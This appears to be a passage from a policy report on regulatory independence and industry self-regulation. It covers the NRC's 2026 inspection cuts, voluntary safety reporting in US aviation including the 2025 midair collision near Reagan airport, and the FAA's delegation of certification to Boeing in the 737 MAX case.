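In the United States, recent pressure for a gentler regulator has come from elected politicians. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and to find ways to improve its inspections. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

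Supporters of the reforms have a serious argument. The executive order blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the consequences of not building reactors, and notes that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. When a reactor isn't built, a coal or gas plant may run instead, and air pollution kills people even without an accident. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Nieh also cites soaring demand for power as a reason to license reactors faster. Builders have also had severe problems with construction and finance, so the NRC is not to blame for everything that has gone wrong, but those problems don't justify a slow review.

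Inspections of existing plants are a separate matter, because cutting them does not directly get a new reactor built. In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed a cut of 38 per cent in the hours they spend on routine inspections. A typical site with two reactors gets 2,012 hours a year, so it would get about 1,250. The staff's paper, King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, justifies this with three trends:

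| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Events or faults that could have led to a serious accident | Down about 60% over 25 years |
| Reactor shutdowns known as scrams | Since 2020, about half the yearly average of 2000–2004 |
| Inspection findings above the lowest level of concern | Since 2015, about 70% below the yearly average of 2000–2014 |

The paper acknowledges that scrams have risen slightly in recent years, and that findings fell partly because the NRC changed how it scores security problems. Still, plants seem to have become safer. *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that plants now need less oversight because their performance improved while the hours stayed roughly constant.

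Plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them for about 2,000 hours a year or more, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave with 1,250. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* disputes that the hours were constant, because they peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and then fell. Crowell offers this as a criticism of the paper, but it slightly helps the case for cuts, because the NRC has already reduced its hours by about a sixth without obvious harm.

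The money saved looks small. The NRC charged a little over $300 an hour in 2025, so 765 fewer hours would save a site about $240,000 a year. Even if reduced preparation and paperwork doubled that saving, one extra emergency shutdown every 20 years would cancel it, because INPO estimates that each shutdown costs $10 million. A better argument for cutting the hours is that experts are scarce and the NRC needs them to review new designs. Weaver wants to train inspectors for licensing work. Crowell doubts that people can switch so easily, and points out that the agency has just lost staff at a historically high rate.

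### What the NRC decided to cut

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), but they cut one important inspection more than the staff had asked. In this inspection, engineering teams look for hidden faults in a plant's design and in changes to it. The staff wanted to reduce it from 280 hours a year to 175. At Nieh's urging, the commissioners also changed it from annual to once every three years (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The inspection now averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent. Crowell had voted for the staff's version on the condition that nobody reduce the frequency before reviewing whether the new inspection worked.

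In another case the commissioners were more cautious than their staff, who had proposed abolishing the team that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. Crowell and Weaver both wanted to keep the team, and it was cut from four people to two instead, according to NRC slides.

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a minor problem. Plants still have to fix these problems, but some will now appear only in the company's own records. Weaver thinks this will make the NRC's findings more consistent. The change will also reduce the number of findings in public reports, even if plants get no safer, so the NRC will need another way to tell whether its cuts have done harm.

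Security is moving towards self-inspection too. By 2028, the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. Companies will run the drills themselves while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Before the NRC approved the change, one of its employees told CNN that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

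### Pressure or purpose

Nieh defended the changes in March 2026 at a public discussion with the heads of INPO and the industry's main lobby group. He said he was confident in the decisions because, while working at the NRC, a utility and INPO, he had seen how well the plants perform and how INPO maintains that performance. When the moderator asked about independence, he answered that working with the rest of the government to get more energy was "not pressure. That's purpose" (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). INPO's president thought the NRC was moving in exactly the right direction. The lobby group's president said they all had the same goal but different roles.

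This sounds a lot like what Kwak calls cultural capture, but a friendly panel is weak evidence of it. Nieh's experience might well have taught him which inspections are useless. The cuts also have a simpler explanation, since Congress asked for a more efficient agency and the president ordered it to reduce burdens.

The 1974 law freed the NRC from having to promote nuclear power. It offers the commission much less protection from a president who wants to promote nuclear power, particularly one who can dismiss commissioners at will. Voters are entitled to elect a government that accepts more nuclear risk in return for more electricity, and that choice is not regulatory capture. But a commissioner who expects to be dismissed for an unwelcome decision may stop telling the government how large the risk is.

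In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking Nieh whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect of its reforms, which by then included 27 rulemakings. One of them would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The letter supports an efficient regulator but asks for the evidence behind each change and for any formal objections by NRC staff.

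### Relying on INPO when the regulator steps back

Crowell writes that INPO's work should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them. One reason is that INPO's strength depends on the NRC's. Suppose a plant saves 8 units a year by neglecting a precaution, and INPO catches it half the time. When it is caught, embarrassment in front of other executives is a penalty of 10, and any action by the NRC adds 30. If the NRC always acts on INPO's warnings, the expected penalty is half of 40, or 20, and the plant complies. If the NRC acts only one time in ten, the expected penalty falls to 6.5, which is less than the 8 saved, so the plant neglects the precaution even though INPO is just as likely to catch it.

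Nieh would cut NRC inspections because the industry polices itself well, but that self-policing may depend partly on the inspections. The effect of the cuts may be small, because the NRC keeps its power to close a plant and at least two resident inspectors will stay at every existing site. It could be larger for new companies that have not joined INPO and have no record of good performance to justify lighter inspection.

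Weaver answers that the NRC can restore the hours if safety declines significantly. That works for problems that show up quickly, such as more frequent shutdowns. But corrosion or a faulty earthquake estimate can go unnoticed for years while a plant's record looks excellent. Crowell also recalls that before Three Mile Island the NRC had become preoccupied with licensing new plants and paid too little attention to the ones already running. He asked the staff to propose, by the end of 2026, how they would measure the effects of the cuts and what results would show that oversight had become too weak.

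## Does voluntary reporting in aviation lead to action?

An inspector who looks in the right place can find corrosion on a reactor, but many errors in aviation leave no physical evidence. If a crew misunderstands an instruction, descends too early and just clears a mountain, often only the pilots know, and they have good reason to keep quiet.

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had quickly warned its own pilots, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, but other airlines heard nothing. NASA (2017) adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also knew about the near miss but had no way to pass the lesson on.

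### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if someone else received the reports, so it gave the job to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

- A pilot, mechanic, controller or anyone else describes a mistake or hazard to NASA.
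- NASA stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and it deletes other details that could identify people.
- NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes its findings. The FAA does not ask for names or use the report to punish anyone.
- If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported within ten days.

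The waiver covers only inadvertent mistakes by people whom the FAA has not found in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

Suppose a pilot would lose 100 from a suspension, and the FAA has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the pilot's mistake by itself. Keeping quiet then carries an expected loss of 5, while confessing to a regulator that punishes every violation means losing 100. Reporting to NASA takes perhaps 1 in time and trouble and removes the expected loss of 5, so even a pilot who cares nothing about other people's safety gains by reporting.

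Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by the late 1990s, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The increase suggests that pilots trust the system, but the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong, because pilots choose what to report and may not notice every close call.

### The airlines' own programmes

NASA can't question a pilot again once it has returned the report's identification strip, and it can't change how an airline trains its crews. Since the late 1990s airlines have therefore run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews every report and tries to agree on what to do.

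Under the FAA's *AC 120-66A* (2000), if the committee could not agree on what to do about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decided, though the FAA generally could not use the report itself to punish the pilot. Reckless or criminal conduct gets no protection. The union resembles the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, except that it represents the people who made the mistakes, and nobody on the committee represents passengers.

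Companies get a similar deal. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) explains that the agency forgoes enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake at an airport without a control tower, and reported it. The pilots spoke freely to investigators and explained that the only lights they could see were the taxiway's. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the report led to a quick fix before another crew could make the same mistake. If the FAA had simply fined the pilots, nobody might have learned about the box.

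Airlines also pool data in ASIAS, a database launched in 2007 that combines reports with data from flight recorders and radar. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it and removes identifying details, so no airline can look directly at a competitor's data, but each can compare its own record with the average. By 2018, contributing airlines accounted for 99 per cent of US commercial airline operations.

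The pooled data showed that terrain alarms, which warn pilots that they are flying too close to the ground, were sounding when there was no danger. Pilots were starting to ignore them. After analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, the industry adopted two measures to prevent them, and pilots reported fewer false alarms.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Those two measures came from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry founded in 1997. The team adopted a White House commission's goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent by 2007.

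The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's slides from about 2008 describe how the team chose what to do. It started with the 7,484 deaths in airline accidents worldwide between 1987 and 1996. More than 60 per cent were in accidents where the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or lost control in flight. Mid-air collisions came fifth, with 506 deaths in two accidents.

Teams of 45 to 50 specialists then went through accidents step by step and listed more than 450 contributing factors. They proposed over 900 remedies, assessed how well each would work, and chose 70 for the final plan. The chosen remedies included terrain alarms, better landing guidance and changes to pilot training. Airlines, manufacturers and the government agreed to carry them out, and a separate group tracked the results.

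The team reported that the US fatal accident rate fell by 82 per cent between 1996 and 2007, slightly more than its goal. The FAA says fatality risk fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, but it also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. One regulation required airlines to fit terrain alarms by 2005, so this measure, perhaps the most valuable in the plan, was not voluntary.

Something besides the plan was probably making flying safer. The team expected the full plan to reduce fatality risk by 74 per cent by 2020, but the accident rate had already fallen further than that by 2007, when 23 of the 70 measures were unfinished. The forecast and the result measure slightly different things, though, and the forecast may have been cautious. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate a lot, even in the five-year averages the team used.

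The team probably deserves some of the credit, because it directed money and attention to the accidents that caused most of the deaths. No comparable group of American airlines stayed outside the programme, so the team's share is hard to estimate.

Outsiders can't tell which airlines adopted the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's measures, either. Federal law lets the FAA keep voluntarily supplied safety information from the public if it first issues an order explaining why. The FAA's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) applied this protection to information about airlines' compliance with the team's measures. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposes a broader order for the body that now oversees the team. It states that airlines have "wide discretion" over whether to adopt the measures, and the order would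 keep secret indefinitely whether a particular airline had done so.

### An audit as a condition of membership

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003 as a voluntary standard. Airlines that sold seats on each other's flights had been inspecting their partners one by one, and IOSA let them rely on a single audit by an accredited organisation instead. The chemical distributors accepted outside checks for the same reason.

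IATA later made the audit a condition of membership, and non-member airlines can also take it. A public register lists every airline that has passed, so passengers, insurers and potential partners can see which airlines are missing, though they can't read the audit reports.

IATA's yearly safety reports have generally shown fewer accidents per flight among registered airlines than among others. But well-run airlines, and those in countries with strict regulators, may be more likely to seek an audit or to pass one. Suppose ten airlines with strict regulators have 1 accident per million flights each, ten with weak regulators have 3, and all fly equally often. If nine of the first group and three of the second register, registered airlines will average 1.5 accidents per million flights and the others 2.75, even though registration has no effect on safety.

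| | Strict regulator | Weak regulator | Average accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered airlines | 9 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Unregistered airlines | 1 | 7 | 2.75 |

In this example, registered airlines appear 45 per cent safer even though the audit changes nothing. A fairer test would follow individual airlines before and after they registered, especially those that registered only to keep their membership. Even if the audit doesn't change how airlines behave, the register may help passengers by separating safer airlines from more dangerous ones.

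### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying at night along Route 4, which followed the river's east bank beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter that kept close to the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

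The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, found many causes. Its *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review it and act on warnings. The helicopter's crew also failed to stay clear of the jet, an overloaded controller gave inadequate warnings, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

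Many warnings preceded the DCA midair collision. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' full analysis, which draws on both voluntary reports and automatic records.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | About 1.5 |
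| Collision alarms, 2023–2025 | Alarms telling airline crews to climb or descend | About 15 |
| Radar records, 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airliner | 5.6 |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Helicopters and aeroplanes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

Controllers had also filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023, though these covered every kind of safety concern.

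Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably harmless, because pilots who can see each other may pass that close on purpose. Gizmodo reports 15,214 such events in total, 85 of them serious. By coincidence, pilots also filed 85 reports. The sources count different things, so comparing them does not give the share of close calls that pilots reported. But anyone who relied on voluntary reports would have seen only a small part of the traffic problem.

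The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, reviewed its pilots' reports and contributed to the shared database, but it had no access to the FAA's radar records or risk-detection system. The database could draw on some of the automatic records, but its analysts were not actively monitoring them. The Army did not take part in the database or track its helicopters' heights. The brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

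The FAA's air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to most of these sources but missed the danger. Its risk-detection system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classified none as a near mid-air collision.

Local controllers had noticed the danger anyway. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that stretch of Route 4 and marking danger spots on pilots' charts. The FAA refused to mark the charts because it used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground. Members of the group recalled hearing little from senior managers about why the route wasn't moved.

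Voluntary reporting was fairly good at finding the hazard, but nobody who received the warnings had both the power and the will to act on them. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, it changed its procedures. The FAA had no regular process for telling operators about such events, so most had no chance to do the same.

The FAA was also in an awkward position because it both ran the control tower and regulated aviation safety. A separate office had overseen the air traffic organisation since 2004, but that office was also part of the FAA. Controllers said they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports, but some current and former FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. A promise not to punish honest mistakes may not protect someone who criticises a manager's decision.

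### Who gains from reporting, and who has to act

Aviation has largely solved the free-rider problem for reporting itself. Unlike the precautions in the ten-firm example, sharing data can be worth more to an airline than it costs. Suppose sharing costs an airline 1 a year, and only airlines that share data can see how they compare with the industry average, a comparison worth 3 to each of them. An airline then gains 2 by joining, whatever its competitors do. Protection from penalties raises the gain further, and an airline learns from its own pilots' reports even if no other airline shares any.

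Airlines have less to gain from acting on the data. A new training course or alarm costs money, may mostly guard against accidents that the airline would never have had anyway, and earns no public credit if the FAA keeps the airline's name secret. The limited pressure to act comes mainly from the regulator. FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that the safety team identifies, and can watch an airline more closely if it has not. Since 2018, every scheduled US airline has also had to run a formal system for finding and managing its risks.

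The FAA has occasionally tried publicity. In 2009 it asked airlines for written commitments to safety practices, then published the names of 30 that had not complied (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The FAA's head, Randy Babbitt, said the public would judge their reluctance. Naming airlines is a sanction that is easy to impose, but it can be unfair to airlines too small to run the programmes.

None of this pressure reached the Army, which used the same airspace but did not share its data. The Army looks like a free-rider, although the investigators found neglect and thin staffing rather than a calculated decision. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he spent half his time on flight safety.

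The NTSB's independence helps because the FAA takes part in nearly every other stage. The FAA sits on the airlines' committees, helps lead the safety team and decides what the public may see. It had little reason to publish evidence against its own air traffic organisation. The NTSB could combine records that the airline, the Army and the FAA had looked at separately, and name the FAA's decisions as a cause. In May 2026 the head of the FAA told Congress that the agency had failed to act on warnings, as Asia Insurance Post's *FAA says it failed to address warning signals* (2026) reported.

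The investigators also want the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. This would not undermine confidential reporting, because radar records do not depend on pilots' candour. Similarly, some of the evidence in the incident reports that AI companies are planning depends on employees' honesty, and some comes from automatic logs. The NTSB has also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how the FAA's control towers manage and share safety data, and to publish the results.

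But the NTSB usually investigates after people have died, and it can only recommend changes. It had long urged the FAA to require equipment that gives pilots more detailed warnings about nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing rules were adequate. Two months later, the jet's crew heard the warning "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. In the investigators' simulation, better equipment would have warned them 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look.

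The FAA can act quickly when it has to. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB urged it to ban helicopters from that stretch of Route 4 whenever jets were using the conflicting runway. Three days later, the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether. Its own controllers had first proposed moving the stretch after a near miss more than a decade earlier.

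## Can aircraft makers certify their own work?

The FAA must certify the design of a new airliner model before airlines can fly it in the United States. Under a practice called delegation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, witnessing tests and approving designs on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA delegates because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, decades before the FAA existed, and regulators in other countries also delegate. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

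### From individual designees to company units

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer. The company paid them, but on certification matters they answered to FAA specialists.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises the company, which sets up a unit to make findings for the FAA and manages the unit's members. Until a 2020 reform, the company also appointed them. Boeing's unit had more than 1,000 people, according to an expert panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. While making a finding, a unit member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but still depends on Boeing for pay and promotion.

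The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA meant to delegate certification of low-risk, well-understood designs and keep its own engineers on anything new or safety-critical. But the FAA relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which parts are new or safety-critical.

### ValuJet and Southwest

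Two earlier scandals had raised doubts about the FAA's independence. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed oxygen generators without safety caps, and they ignited in a cargo hold that had no smoke detector or extinguisher. Investigators blamed both companies, and also blamed the FAA for not requiring that equipment. Three months before the crash, an FAA staff report had recommended making ValuJet requalify as an airline, but the FAA let it keep flying.

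At the time, the law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as keep it safe, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote reactors. Later in 1996, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation. This took away an official reason to be lenient with airlines, but it did not change how closely FAA staff worked with them.

The second scandal came from those working relationships. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It reported this under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme to avoid punishment. The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest accepted the disclosure but let the aircraft carry passengers for several more days before anyone inspected them. Some had cracks. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had worked with the supervisor.

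Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. The FAA adopted a new rule in 2011, and Congress wrote a similar one into law the next year. The rule bars inspectors from representing an airline before the FAA for two years after overseeing it. They can still take other jobs at the airline, so the rule only partly restricts the revolving door. It also doesn't address delegation, because unit members make the FAA's decisions while working for the company.

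### How MCAS grew more powerful

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward on the wing, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and pushed the nose down.

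The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed a second signal confirming the forces on the aircraft, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing managers approved a stronger version in March 2016 that could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far, and no longer needed the second signal. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

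Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if this stronger system failed. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the advice of engineers who did not report to him. What Boeing's engineers knew was evidently not reaching the person approving the change, let alone the regulator.

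### What the FAA was not told

The committee found several occasions on which Boeing staff learned something important about the aircraft and did not pass it on.

| Date | What Boeing staff knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that anyone told it |
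| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agreed | The committee found no evidence that the unit member told it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS | Officials who agreed hours later to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know |
| June 2016 | A unit member worried about faulty sensor data after a test flight | The unit member did not tell it |
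| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing disclosed it only after the first crash |

The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. At least four unit members knew of the result and did not report it. However, Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents containing the result, and the committee accepted that some of the nondisclosure it criticised broke no FAA rule.

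According to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing system because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

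The FAA at first kept the approval of MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not given those engineers and officials a full account, and the FAA had not put together what its own offices knew.

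### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention how they had regained control.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty maintenance and the incomplete report contributed, but a single bad sensor should not have been able to put an airliner into a dive.

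After the crash the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

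### Capture, deception or both

The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes, which is hard to dismiss as partisan.

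By Carpenter and Moss's strict test, the handling of MCAS looks more like deception than capture, because the FAA did not knowingly bend its rules. It resembles the Davis-Besse case, in which a nuclear operator misled the NRC. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who was charged.

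Other evidence fits capture better. The committee reports that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56 per cent of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affecting safety. These staff knew the work, but we cannot tell from a survey how many decisions changed. Managers may also sometimes have had good technical reasons to disagree with their staff.

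Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Those who answered may not have been typical, but even a much lower figure would have been a problem, because unit members were supposed to decide independently of their employer.

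The FAA had reason to expect this. In 2015 it had reached a settlement with Boeing after findings that some unit members had represented the company's interests instead of the FAA's. Boeing promised that the unit's two most senior people would not advocate for the company. It also paid $12 million, compared with gross profits of more than $80 billion over the years when most of the violations occurred.

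### The accident record as a defence

Defenders of delegation point out that flying became much safer while the FAA was delegating more. In the nearly ten years between a crash in February 2009 and the first MAX crash, accidents on scheduled US airlines killed one passenger. Company units took over from individual designees around the start of that period. After the MAX crashes, an official committee of aviation experts reviewed the certification system and concluded in January 2020 that it was effective and that delegation was an important part of it.

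This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always dangerous. But it is a weak test of company units, because most of the airliners flying in that decade were certified before those units existed. Airlines' training and better warning equipment also reduced accidents. The MAX was one of the first new Boeing models that the FAA certified entirely under the new arrangement, and two of them crashed within five months of each other.

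The expert committee also thought that treating the MAX as a new aircraft, instead of a modified 737, would not have made its certification more rigorous. That may be right if Boeing would still have described MCAS the same way, because the FAA would still have lacked the information it needed.

### The 2020 reform law

Three weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. It required the agency to ["delegate fully"](U.S. Code) the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless an investigation showed a need for limits.

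 The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction and added several protections:

- The FAA must approve each new unit member whom an aircraft designer selects from 2022 onwards. Under the U.S. Code, it can let someone start provisionally for up to 30 days while it decides. The company still proposes the candidates, so this only partly restores the older system.
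- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work breaks the law and can face a personal fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that interference includes undue pressure and assigning members work unrelated to certification.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail and how its design later changes. This applies even to work that the FAA has delegated.
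- The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- An expert panel must review the safety culture of companies that certify their own airliners, and whether they can be trusted with delegated work.

The duty to disclose is probably the most important change, because it covers MCAS almost exactly. The company must now provide such information, so unit members no longer have to decide whether to volunteer it. But the duty works only if the company recognises that a system is dangerous or changes the flight path, and the next serious flaw may not resemble MCAS.

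### What the expert panel found

The expert panel spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewing over 250 people, and in February 2024 it reported 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing had moved the managers of its certification unit away from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel thought these changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but not enough. Managers could still punish a member through pay or the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

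Some members rarely spoke to their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Company supervisors who influenced members' pay also helped to audit their work for the FAA. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the reforms worked, Boeing had none.

Boeing's channels for reporting safety concerns had similar weaknesses. Employees doubted that the company's main reporting system would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

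The panel's evidence has limits. It relied mainly on interviews and did not estimate how common retaliation was, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Still, people were describing these problems five years after the crashes, even though Boeing had strong reason to fix them.

Interviewees said FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. In such a case, a unit member could be stricter than the regulator and still be overruled. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all 53 recommendations.

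The panel also traced how Boeing adopted a voluntary standard. In 2009 the FAA asked whether it should require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks. Boeing replied that companies would ideally adopt such systems voluntarily, making regulation unnecessary, and that it expected little benefit itself. It promised in the 2015 settlement to introduce one, but the FAA did not accept Boeing's system until 2020, after both crashes. In 2024 the panel found that many employees did not understand it and doubted that it would last. The FAA made these systems compulsory for manufacturers that year.

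### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the review panel reported, a plug covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

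Letting Boeing do the final inspection does not explain this accident. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. According to the FAA (2025), it stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The Alaska Airlines jet was a MAX, so the FAA had issued its certificate. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot see behind its wall panels, whether the inspector works for Boeing or the FAA.

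The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied with their quality. This was a stronger sanction than a typical fine because it prevented Boeing from earning more by building the MAX faster.

### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). The FAA also renewed the authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years from June 2025.

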